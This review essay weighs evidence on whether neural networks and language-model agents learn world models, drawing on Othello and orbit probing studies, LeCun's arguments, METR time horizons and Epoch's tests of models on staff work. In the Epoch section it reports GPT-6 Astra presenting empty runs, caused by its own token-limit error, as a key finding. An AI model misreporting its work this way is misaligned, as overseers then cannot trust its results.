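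The best-known experiments used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They then trained *probes*, small networks that predict the contents of each square from the transformer's internal activity. The probes succeeded, even though the move lists don't record which discs have changed colour. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a simpler, linear probe works well if it labels discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white.

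Li and colleagues also tested whether the transformer uses its encoding of the board. When they altered its activity to encode a different board, its predicted moves changed to suit that board. This is much stronger evidence than a probe provides, because a probe can pick up information that doesn't affect the network's output. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) add in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that when researchers can decode several different descriptions of a situation, probing can't reveal which one the network relies on.

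Models have done less well when tested under changed conditions. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. On ordinary journeys, the models almost always proposed legal turns, which made them seem to know the city. But the street map implied by their directions contained streets that don't exist, and the models often failed to reach the destination after an unexpected detour.

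### What Othello networks carry over to new tasks

Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks rely on a world model when they learn something new. They reasoned that knowledge of how a world works should affect how a learner generalizes from a few examples. For Othello, they gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on 100 labelled examples. Because different orders of moves can produce the same board, a network that relies on a model of the board should give the same label to two move lists that end in the same position. It should also be able to give different labels to lists that end in different positions.

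They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and scored each network on both abilities, with 1 as perfect and 0 as uninformative. A transformer pretrained on millions of Othello games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, about the same as the 0.71 scored by a transformer without this pretraining. For telling different boards apart, the pretrained transformer scored 0.62 and the other scored 0.84. Pretraining improved the treatment of identical boards in the other four network designs, but it made all five designs worse at telling different boards apart.

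A plausible explanation, from Vafa and colleagues, is that the networks learned only as much about the board as they needed to predict legal moves. Many different boards allow the same moves, so a network can predict them without knowing where every disc is. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got discs wrong in ways that did not change which moves were legal.

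Although legal moves later in the game depend on the whole board, a transformer can work out what it needs at every step from the full list of moves, without carrying a complete board forward. Another of their experiments fits this account. When the task was to track a position on a line of up to five places, the transformer did consistently worse than recurrent and state-space networks, which have to carry a running summary from step to step.

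Learning random labels is an unusual task, so a low score on it might not matter in practice. Vafa and colleagues also tested the networks on more natural questions, such as which player has more discs, or whether most of black's discs are in the top half of the board. Networks that scored better on the random labels also learned to answer these questions better.

These findings are consistent with the earlier Othello results. Li and colleagues showed that a transformer uses information about the board to predict moves, while Vafa and colleagues showed that networks trained in the same way make little use of it when they learn another task. A planner would need to apply such information to new tasks, because a reusable world model is meant to serve goals nobody had in mind during training.

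### Planetary orbits

Othello has rules that people invented, and one might expect a network to do better with the regularities of nature. Vafa and colleagues chose planetary motion because its history contains two very different kinds of understanding. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Newton found the force that produces the ellipses:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

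where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also covers falling apples and tides, about which ellipses are no help.

The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions. On solar systems it had never seen, the transformer scored above 0.9999 on R², a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the right answer for 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other 99% were poor.

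To find out what the transformer had learned instead, they trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems, then used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. They repeated this with five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three of the five didn't include distance. The search found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that was given the true masses and distances.

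No one can work out the strength of the force on a planet from its positions alone, because the planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit. Vafa and colleagues adjusted their tests so that this wouldn't make them unfair. For our solar system, they rescaled the forces on each planet so that its mass didn't matter, and in the larger test they gave the network two true values for every orbit. They also tried systems of two bodies with similar masses and again got a meaningless formula.

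Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the training set-up caused the failure. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and at the start of training, tokens for neighbouring positions are as unrelated as tokens for opposite ends of the solar system. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned only a rough map of space. A linear probe recovered positions with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. The law of gravity depends on the square of distance, so a network that can't measure distance accurately has little chance of finding it.

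So they gave their transformers ordinary numbers instead of tokens. At first this made the predictions worse, because small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the network to recover from its own errors, and it then predicted orbits more accurately than the token version.

They also varied how many past positions the network could see. Newton's law makes the next position depend on only two:

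next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration.

When the network was given only two past positions, a linear probe recovered the force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. This resembled Newton's approach, which computes motion from force. When the network was given a hundred positions, the probe recovered the force less well (about 0.9) but recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (about 0.998), which resembled Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses.

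This is good evidence that transformers can represent forces and that the 2025 failure was partly due to design. It is weaker evidence that they learn Newtonian mechanics. Liu and colleagues used only probes, so they showed that the force can be decoded, not that the network uses it or could apply it to a new problem. Their task was also easier because the sun's pull had the same strength in every simulation, so the force depended only on the planet's position, which was part of the input.

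The less Newtonian network also predicted better. Using a hundred positions made it more robust to noise and more accurate over long stretches, so training for accuracy would favour fitting an ellipse over learning Newton's law. Liu and colleagues suspect that only a network that has learned the underlying law will work in situations far outside its training data, but they don't test this. A simple test would be to give the planet a push halfway round its orbit. Newton's law would still predict its path, but a network that had fitted an ellipse to the earlier positions would get it wrong.

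Language-model agents can't use that remedy in any case, because they need the history of a session and not just its last two lines.

### From small networks to language models

The networks in these experiments learned only from move lists or coordinates. A large language model is also trained on explanations of Othello and textbooks on mechanics, so it can state Newton's law without having discovered it, and an agent can write the law into a program and run it. The program is then an explicit world model, and it hardly matters how well the network itself models gravity. The experiments are most relevant to knowledge that people haven't written down, such as how a particular company's software behaves or how a wet cup slides.

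There is reason to expect language models to learn some of this, since Zhu notes that predicting text can teach a model both the effects of actions and how to infer which action caused a change. Research on language models has produced versions of all three findings. Gurnee and Tegmark decoded a rough map of the world from the activity of language models, which shows only that the information is present. Studies reviewed by Vafa and colleagues found that language models can piece together a fact from hints scattered through their training data and apply it to new tasks, which comes closer to showing that models use what they learn. Testing changed conditions, Yan, Chen and Cho (2025) found that language models made inconsistent predictions about the same molecule when it was written in different notations.

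These results come from different models and different subjects, so they don't settle whether language models in general contain world models. A language model may represent a file system reliably and molecules poorly. In the Othello and orbit experiments, both networks performed well on the kind of data they had trained on, and their weaknesses appeared only when researchers changed the task. Success at the original task is therefore not enough to show that a network has a reliable world model.

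The extraction method of Richens and colleagues could be useful here because it needs only an agent's choices, not its weights. Suppose a test in a software project fails at random one time in five. A researcher could let an agent choose between two goals. The first is to create one file and then see at most k failures in a hundred runs of the test, and the second is to create a different file and then see more than k. The value of k at which the agent switches goals would show the failure rate it is acting on. The researcher could then move the project to a slower machine, where the test fails more often, and check whether that value rises by the right amount. The agent would have to choose before running the test, because otherwise the experiment would measure how well it learns from trials, although that may be the more useful skill for software.

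## The argument that models trained mainly on text cannot master the physical world

Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found the world-model company AMI Labs, argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. Fei-Fei Li makes part of the same case. Neither presents it as a single proof, but LeCun's 2022 paper, his later slides and talks, and Li's *From Words to Worlds* (2025) together supply four premises:

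1. A language model writes one token at a time, so its errors compound until long outputs almost always fail.
2. Text contains too little information about the physical world.
3. Predicting every token or pixel wastes capacity on details that nobody can predict, so a model should predict latent states.
4. Acting well requires a search over the predicted consequences of actions, and language models do not perform one.

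The premises are largely independent, so a good reply to one leaves the others intact.

### Compounding errors

In a set of lecture slides, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025), LeCun wrote that autoregressive language models "are doomed". An autoregressive model adds each token it produces to its own input before producing the next. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

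P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 0.01 and n = 100, the probability that the whole answer is correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 1,000 tokens, it is about 1 in 23,000. Better training lowers e, but the blog post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* points out that halving the error rate only doubles the length of answer a model can manage. LeCun's slide states that the problem cannot be fixed without a major redesign.

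Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that the error probability e is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that a model can never recover from an error.

Recovery makes the largest difference. If an agent catches and repairs 90% of its errors, its rate of lasting errors falls to 0.001 per token, and its chance of success over 100 tokens rises to about 90%. That chance still decays exponentially with length, falling to 37% at 1,000 tokens. The exponential decay stops only if every error remains repairable. Miranda describes this case as a chain with two states, on track and off track. If an agent goes off track with probability e at each step and gets back with probability r, its long-run probability of being on track is r / (r + e), however long the task.

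| Tokens | No repair, e = 0.01 | 90% of errors repaired, the rest permanent | Every error repairable, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 91% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 37% | 91% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | under 0.01% | 91% |

Fixing a bug in a copy of the code resembles the case in the last column, because the agent can read the error message and undo the edit. A robot that drops a cup on a stone floor can't undo its mistake. The formula therefore still partly applies to physical work, where more mistakes are irreversible, but it applies to the rate of irreversible mistakes, which may be far lower than the overall rate.

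The independence assumption is also doubtful, because errors often come in clusters. LeCun himself called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. A model might misread one request in ten, get every token of that answer wrong, and answer the other nine perfectly. Its error rate per token would be 10%, so the formula would predict almost certain failure over 100 tokens, but the model would succeed nine times in ten at any length.

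LeCun could reply that e covers only fatal errors. A wrong step that the model notices and corrects before reaching the right answer would not count, because it never took the model outside the set of correct answers. This makes the formula easier to defend but much less alarming. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens and succeeds half the time would have an e of about 7 in a million, and the argument does not rule out such a value. Any single success rate fits the formula for some e, so a test has to compare success rates at several lengths. Miranda proposes to do this for language models that work with a strict checker, such as the proof checker Lean, but gives no results. Language-model agents' progress on long software tasks suggests that fatal errors have become rare there.

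Models do seem to need outside feedback to correct their mistakes. Yin Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, reports that models remain largely ineffective at correcting their own answers without it. One of the three models in that study was GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so the result may be out of date. Training models on their own mistakes should also help. *Contra LeCun* describes a dataset of language models' errors followed by human corrections, but says that anyone is unlikely to build one big enough. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers now produces something similar without human correctors, because training can reward attempts in which the model goes wrong, recovers and succeeds.

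Errors also compound in world models, because a planner builds each prediction on the last. LeCun calls this autoregressive in his April 2026 slides, which no longer include the formula. In *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026) train their models on chains of several predictions, partly because single-step training prepares them badly for this. Their planner also observes again after every action, much as a language-model agent reads the output of every command. Compounding is therefore a reason to check results often with either kind of model, but little reason to prefer one over the other.

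### How much text leaves out

LeCun wrote in 2022 that much of human common sense "is not represented in any text" and comes from interacting with the physical world. Li calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark". One of her examples is how Watson and Crick used models of metal and wire to work out DNA's structure. The Decoder quotes her view that text alone cannot capture this kind of reasoning.

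LeCun supports the claim with a calculation that he has repeated for years:

- A language model trains on about 3 × 10¹³ tokens of 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes.
- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, each carrying about 1 byte per second. That makes 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

LeCun's multiplication is right, and 16,000 hours over four years is a plausible 11 hours a day, but some of the related figures are less reliable. The 2025 slides put the time needed to read all the text at 450,000 years, at 12 hours a day and 250 words a minute. The correct figure for his 2 × 10¹³ words is about 300,000 years; he seems to have used the number of tokens instead. The 2026 slides use 9 hours a day and correctly give 400,000 years. 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026), an edited transcript of his September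 2026 keynote at the computer vision conference ECCV, puts the child's waking hours at 60,000, although four years contain only about 35,000 hours in total.

Even with the right figures, the child has taken in less than a third more data than the language model. The rate of 1 byte per second is a round number, and at half that rate the language model would be ahead. The calculation supports only the claim that the two quantities are similar in size, which is still surprising because a child of four has read nothing.

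The more serious objection is that bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child who looks at a cup on a table for one minute receives 120 million bytes, about as many as 250 novels contain, but after the first second nearly all of them repeat what came before. The eye removes some redundancy, since according to the keynote the retina has 60 to 100 million light-sensitive cells but only about a million nerve fibres leave each eye. Even so, a motionless cup looks the same from one moment to the next. Text has far less repetition of this kind, because writers mostly leave out what has not changed.

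Redundant data can still be useful, because a system that learns by prediction needs regularities. One way to learn that objects persist is to watch a thousand hours of cups staying where people put them. LeCun's point about common sense is that writers rarely mention such facts. His conclusion may well be right, even though the byte count is weak evidence for it.

The amount of data also doesn't explain why children learn so quickly. V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of video, more than sixty times a four-year-old's waking life, but nobody suggests that it understands kitchens as well as a four-year-old does. Children who are blind from birth learn that dropped objects fall, even though they receive none of the visual data counted in the calculation. Touch and the freedom to act may matter more than the amount of data.

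The second reply is that leading models no longer train on text alone. The University of Virginia School of Data Science's *Spatial Intelligence* notes that Claude and Gemini interpret images and audio. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun agreed that current language models learn effectively from text, images and video, but said they still lack a reliable understanding of physical cause and effect, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026). Li was more specific in the November 2025 essay, writing that leading models with image input rarely did better than chance at estimating distance, orientation and size. The laboratories have since replaced those models.

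Once models train on images, a shortage of information in text can no longer explain everything they get wrong. LeCun points out in his keynote that developers of self-driving cars have billions of hours of recordings from cameras and other sensors, along with what the human drivers did, and still have not built a car that can drive itself everywhere. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. The recordings contain the kind of data that text lacks, so LeCun has to attribute the failure to how the systems learn, which is the subject of his other two premises.

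### Pixels and latent states

LeCun thinks that training the same kind of model on video will not make up for the shortage of physical information in text. A language model handles uncertainty by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which is feasible for a hundred thousand tokens. But even a tiny video frame of 64 × 64 grey pixels, each with 256 possible shades, has 256⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible values, a number with nearly 10,000 digits.

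A model could output one best guess instead, but then it learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a pushed cup rolls left half the time and right half the time. The guess with the smallest average squared error shows two faint cups, one on each side. LeCun's slides cite blurry predictions of this kind from experiments in 2016.

Some details are impossible to predict. The 2022 paper gives the examples of a carpet's texture, leaves moving in the wind and ripples on a pond. In the keynote, LeCun asked his audience to imagine a camera filming the corner of a room. A person might walk into view in the next frame, and no earlier frame contains the information needed to predict that.

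A JEPA avoids predicting pixels. An encoder, Enc, turns the present observation x and the next observation y into latent states, and a predictor, Pred, tries to get from one to the other, given the action a. In slightly simplified form, Terver and colleagues train the system to minimize

L = ‖Pred(Enc(x), a) − Enc(y)‖² + λR.

The first term is the prediction error. Because the model never has to reproduce y itself, the encoder can leave out the ripples and keep the position of the boat. LeCun gives the predictor an extra input for things that matter but that nobody can foresee, such as whether a car ahead will turn left or right at a fork. This input can take several values, one for each possible outcome. Training has to limit how much information it carries, or the predictor could copy the answer from it.

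The term R, weighted by λ, is meant to stop the encoder from giving every observation the same latent state. Researchers call this failure *collapse*, and most technical work on JEPAs has gone into preventing it.

*Contrastive* methods also train on mismatched pairs, such as a cup being pushed and an unrelated kitchen scene, and make the prediction error for those pairs large. LeCun argues against these methods because the number of mismatched examples a model needs may grow exponentially with the size of the latent state. *Distillation* produces the targets with a second copy of the encoder that changes more slowly than the first. It works well in practice, but according to the 2025 slides, "we don't completely understand why it works".

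LeCun prefers to build the remedy into R. In one such method, VICReg, R has a variance part and a covariance part. Imagine an encoder that outputs only two numbers for each image. The variance part penalizes the encoder if either number varies too little across a batch of images, as when both are always zero. The encoder could satisfy this part by setting both numbers to the cup's height, but the covariance part penalizes numbers that rise and fall together. This pushes the encoder to use the second number for something else, such as the cup's tilt. A newer method, SIGReg, projects the latent states onto random directions and penalizes any projection that does not look like a bell curve. LeWorldModel, a 2026 system, uses such a term to replace a "bag of tricks" in earlier JEPAs, according to French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1*.

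These methods still need careful adjustment. In an image-recognition test by Terver and colleagues, SIGReg reached 91% accuracy with λ = 10 but only 27% with λ = 0.1. They also trained a JEPA to navigate two simulated rooms with a wall whose position changed each time. The full system reached its goal in 97% of attempts. When they removed a term that made the model infer the action taken between two successive latent states, but kept both parts of VICReg, it succeeded in only 1%.

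A likely reason is that the wall's position differs between attempts but never changes during one. An encoder can therefore ignore the agent, record only the wall, and still produce latent states that are varied and easy to predict. The information that is easiest to predict isn't always what an agent needs. A hairline crack in a cup, for example, hardly affects most predictions, but it matters a great deal to a robot about to pour boiling water. In his 2022 paper, LeCun acknowledges this difficulty and suggests extra training targets that steer the encoder towards information relevant to the task.

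JEPA has some theoretical support. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that a JEPA with this kind of bell-curve term recovers the true variables of certain simple worlds, up to a linear transformation. The proof requires that the variables keep the same statistics over time and change according to a rule plus random noise. Rolling cups might come close to meeting these conditions, but shattering ones probably wouldn't.

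The strongest evidence against the premise is that video generators work. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, for example, produces photorealistic worlds that respond to actions. Taken literally, the heading on one of the 2025 slides, "Generative Architectures DO NOT Work for Images and video", is therefore false. Video generators avoid the blurred average by sampling one plausible future at a time, so the cup rolls clearly left in one video and clearly right in another. Many of them also predict in a compressed space and turn the result into pixels at the end, which is partway to what LeCun recommends.

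Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, acknowledge the impressive results of video generators but make a more careful objection. They write that modelling every pixel takes a great deal of computation, much of it spent on details irrelevant to the task. Before each move, their own planner tries 200 action sequences of 90 steps and refines them 20 times, which comes to 360,000 predicted steps, each a latent state of 32 numbers. Generating a video frame for each of those steps would take an impractical amount of computation, although a planner built on a video generator would presumably consider fewer options.

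A realistic video can also contain physical errors. Quartz gives the example of someone who puts down a cup of coffee and picks it up a minute later. In the meantime, the cup may have changed colour, moved across the table or disappeared. Newer generators may do this less often. A viewer might forgive an occasional error like this, but a robot reaching for the cup would miss it.

So LeCun's premise holds as a claim about efficiency, not about what is possible. It also applies less directly to language models than it seems to, because a language model with image input doesn't have to predict pixels. It compresses the picture and predicts text or, in a vision-language-action model, movements, so it can ignore the ripples on the pond just as a JEPA can. But it may miss the chance to learn physics by predicting what happens next in large amounts of video that nobody has described in words.

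### Searching over consequences

LeCun classifies language-model agents as System 1 systems, which act without planning. In Seoul, he repeated that language models do not reliably predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

Part of his argument is that a language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token, however hard the problem is, whereas a planner can keep searching until it finds a good enough plan. The keynote treats *chain of thought*, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, as a way to compensate for this, because the many extra tokens give the model more computation.

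It seems fair to call that compensation, but it may also be a form of search. Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup from behind a teapot. A reasoning model could write that reaching over the teapot might knock off the lid, that moving the teapot first requires a free space, that there is one on the left, and that moving the teapot is therefore the better plan. It has then carried out the steps of LeCun's Mode-2 in words, by proposing two actions, predicting a result for each, comparing them and choosing one. A related claim in his 2022 paper, that giving such models a goal on the fly is "essentially impossible", is also out of date, since people now do this whenever they write a prompt.

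An agent can also write a physics program, use it to simulate a thousand pushes and pick the best one. The complete system then searches over predicted consequences, as LeCun recommends, with the language model proposing the actions. A chain of thought relies instead on whatever implicit world model the network has, which can be unreliable, as the Othello and orbit experiments showed. A simulator doesn't have this weakness, but it needs to be given the cup's weight and how slippery it is, which nobody has measured for an unfamiliar cup.

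LeCun's method has advantages for continuous movements. Words work well for choosing whether to grasp a cup by its handle or its rim, but not for setting the angle of a wrist or the force of a grip. If the world model is differentiable, a planner can calculate how a slight change in each movement would alter the predicted cost, and adjust all the movements at once. A robot must also respond to a slipping cup faster than a language model can write a paragraph of reasoning. In LeCun's design, a separate cost function scores every plan, whereas a reasoning model usually evaluates its own proposals and may repeat the mistake that produced them.

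Acting well may not always require searching through possible actions. People pour tea without comparing alternatives, and LeCun himself wants robots to turn practised plans into fast policies. His premise is most convincing for new tasks, where he usually applies it. His favourite example is a ten-year-old who can clear a dinner table and load the dishwasher on the first try.

### "Not enough" and "dead end"

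Most of these disputes are empirical. Only measurements of success on tasks of different lengths can show whether the compounding formula describes real agents. Experiments that change the training data but keep the robot and tasks the same can test how much physical skill a model gets from text, images or recorded actions. The case for latent states depends on which kind of prediction gives better plans for the same computation. The claim about search is partly conceptual, since an agent with no relevant experience and no chance to experiment has little to go on except prediction. Whether predictions in words are accurate and fast enough is an empirical question.

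The premises about text and search are good reasons to think that language alone is not enough. Li seems to hold a similar view, saying in TMTPost's *Fei-Fei Li Lays Out Vision for Spatial Intelligence and Hybrid World Models* that "you can't put out a fire with language alone." According to The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI*, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis also thinks that scaling up language models will not be enough and that further breakthroughs are needed.

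LeCun goes further and considers language models useful but a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). In his 2026 slides, he advises anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on language models. This position requires another premise, either that a language model cannot be a useful part of the finished system or that adding what it lacks would take longer than starting without it. None of the four premises establishes either claim. Developers can respond to a shortage of physical information by adding images and recorded actions, and to weak planning by connecting a simulator or a JEPA. Only the premise that errors compound would count against language models as such, and it is the weakest of the four.

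Even AMI Labs has not ruled out combining world models with models trained partly on text. Quentin Garrido, one of its researchers, proposed in October 2026 that factory robots should pair a world model with a faster vision-language-action model, as 김 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*. The vision-language-action model would be built on a model trained on text and images.

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, says that his company's text-based reasoning models have a "line of sight" to general AI. The replies to LeCun's dead-end argument show at most that nobody has ruled this out. LeCun's dinner-table task would be a fair test of both men's views, provided that a language model ran the robot and the robot had never practised the task.

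## The case that language-model agents suffice for digital tasks

Confidence in language-model agents comes mainly from their work on computers, which suit them because an agent can read most of what it needs as text and undo most of its actions. An attempt also takes only seconds of computing time, and a test can often show whether it worked. A robot clearing a dinner table has much less of each advantage.

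Text is enough even for many programs built around windows and buttons. Most of them supply an *accessibility tree*, a written description of the screen meant mainly for software that reads it aloud to blind people. It lists each button, its label and whether it is active. *Qwen-AgentWorld* uses such descriptions instead of images for phones, browsers and desktop computers. But a map may appear in them as a single box, and no description of the screen shows what a bank's server will do with a request.

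### One bug from report to repair

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more but charges £4.99 for delivery on an order of exactly £50. A programmer writes a test for this case and gives the problem to an agent.

The agent runs the test, and the harness returns the message "expected 0.00, got 4.99". It searches the project for "delivery", finds the line `if total > 50`, and changes `>` to `>=`. Then it runs the project's 212 tests. The new test passes, but a test that used to pass now fails, because orders to remote islands depend on the same line and qualify only above £50. The agent restores the old line using git, a program that stores earlier versions of files. It writes a separate condition for the islands, runs the tests again, and all 212 pass.

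A test revealed the problem with the islands, so the agent did not have to foresee it. Without that test, the first edit would have passed, and the shop would have given away some deliveries by mistake. The agent could also have made ten copies of the project, tried a different edit in each, and kept one that passed. This would be the search over consequences that LeCun recommends, using the real program instead of a learned model.

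An agent that uses trial and error still needs foresight. If the project has 10,000 lines, each line could change in 100 ways and the tests take ten seconds, trying every one-line edit would take about 116 days. The agent went to the right line at once because it predicted that an edit there would change the delivery charge. That prediction, which the agent used to choose what to test, is part of an implicit world model.

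### How long the tasks can be

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how far agents can get under these conditions. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed its best-known measure, the *time horizon*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then had AI models attempt the same ones. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. METR's method amounts to fitting a curve of this form to each model's successes and failures:

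P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the odds of success halve each time task length doubles. A model with a horizon of 27 hours would then complete 80% of tasks that take a person just under 7 hours, and 20% of tasks that take 108 hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year. In METR's older trend, which METR (2026) recalculated in January, horizons doubled every 196 days, a three- to fourfold increase per year. On METR's coding and optimization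 tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

METR needed new tasks because its old ones were too short to measure the time horizon of a model that completes nearly all of them. In a February progress report, METR (2026) noted that most of the old tasks had taken its contractors eight hours or less.

The growth rate seems more trustworthy than the number of hours. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it may come from a few attempts, or from an estimate if nobody succeeded. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either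 direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, because their speed would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

In March, before the new tasks, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the human times might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Noise probably raises the horizons because it makes some easy tasks look long. Success then appears to fall more slowly as tasks get longer, so the estimated length at which it reaches 50% is too high.

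How hard it is to double the length of tasks that AI can complete depends on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Recent doublings, all well above half an hour, have thus been harder to achieve than some of the early ones.

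Even at the low end of these estimates, agents complete many tasks that would take a person a full working day, which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim that compounding errors make long outputs fail. However, Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can use reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks.

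### Operating a computer and playing a long game

Using a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard is closer to ordinary office work than typing commands in a terminal is. In September, Jozefiak (2026) wrote in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* that OpenAI's model was "a generation ahead at using my computer". Jozefiak normally runs an agent on Anthropic's models, so any bias probably favored Anthropic. But this is one user's impression, without measurements, and is little evidence of how often such an agent fails.

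Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at the base difficulty. The player collects cards while climbing a tower, and a bad choice early on can ruin a fight much later. Within a run, the player has to commit to a choice before seeing the result, as with many real decisions. The game is still forgiving to learn, because losing a run does no harm and players have written a great deal about its strategy.

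### Work that people have to grade

Epoch also tested models on its own staff's work, which has no automatic checker. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

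A score of 65% doesn't mean the model did 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met the easier requirements, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. Someone still has to find and fix each mistake. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

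In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these empty runs as a key finding about what the models could do. In another, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had received many examples of Epoch's graphics. Epoch's designer drew a simple one.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers the November round, which tested newer models. Again, none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.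 They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in an agent that has to check its own work.

Results on METR's newer, more open-ended tasks are similar. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs clearly useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR finds that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

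Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmark results and real work is very wide even on technical tasks. By his calculation, horizons extrapolated from METR's measure, at an 80% success rate, are 33 times as long as those OpenAI has seen on its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight because he estimated the METR horizons from scores on a different index. Some gap is still plausible, because tasks from colleagues often lack the complete instructions and the means of checking the answer that benchmark tasks include.

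These results are evidence against the claim that agents can already do all digital work, but they give little support to the claim that agents need a model of the physical world. GPT-6 Astra failed to work out what had caused the empty runs, and the knowledge it lacked was about token limits. A designer who draws a simple chart anticipates what a reader will notice. An agent can't check a reader's reaction by running a test, so in tasks like these it has to predict how a person will respond.

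### Training a language model to predict its environment

If prediction helps with digital work, training agents to predict should make them better at that work. Alibaba's Qwen team tested this in June 2026 with a *language world model*, a language model trained to predict how a digital environment will respond to an agent's action. *Qwen-AgentWorld* covers seven environments: terminals, software projects, web search, web browsers, Android phones, desktop computers, and external tools that an agent calls through a standard connection called MCP.

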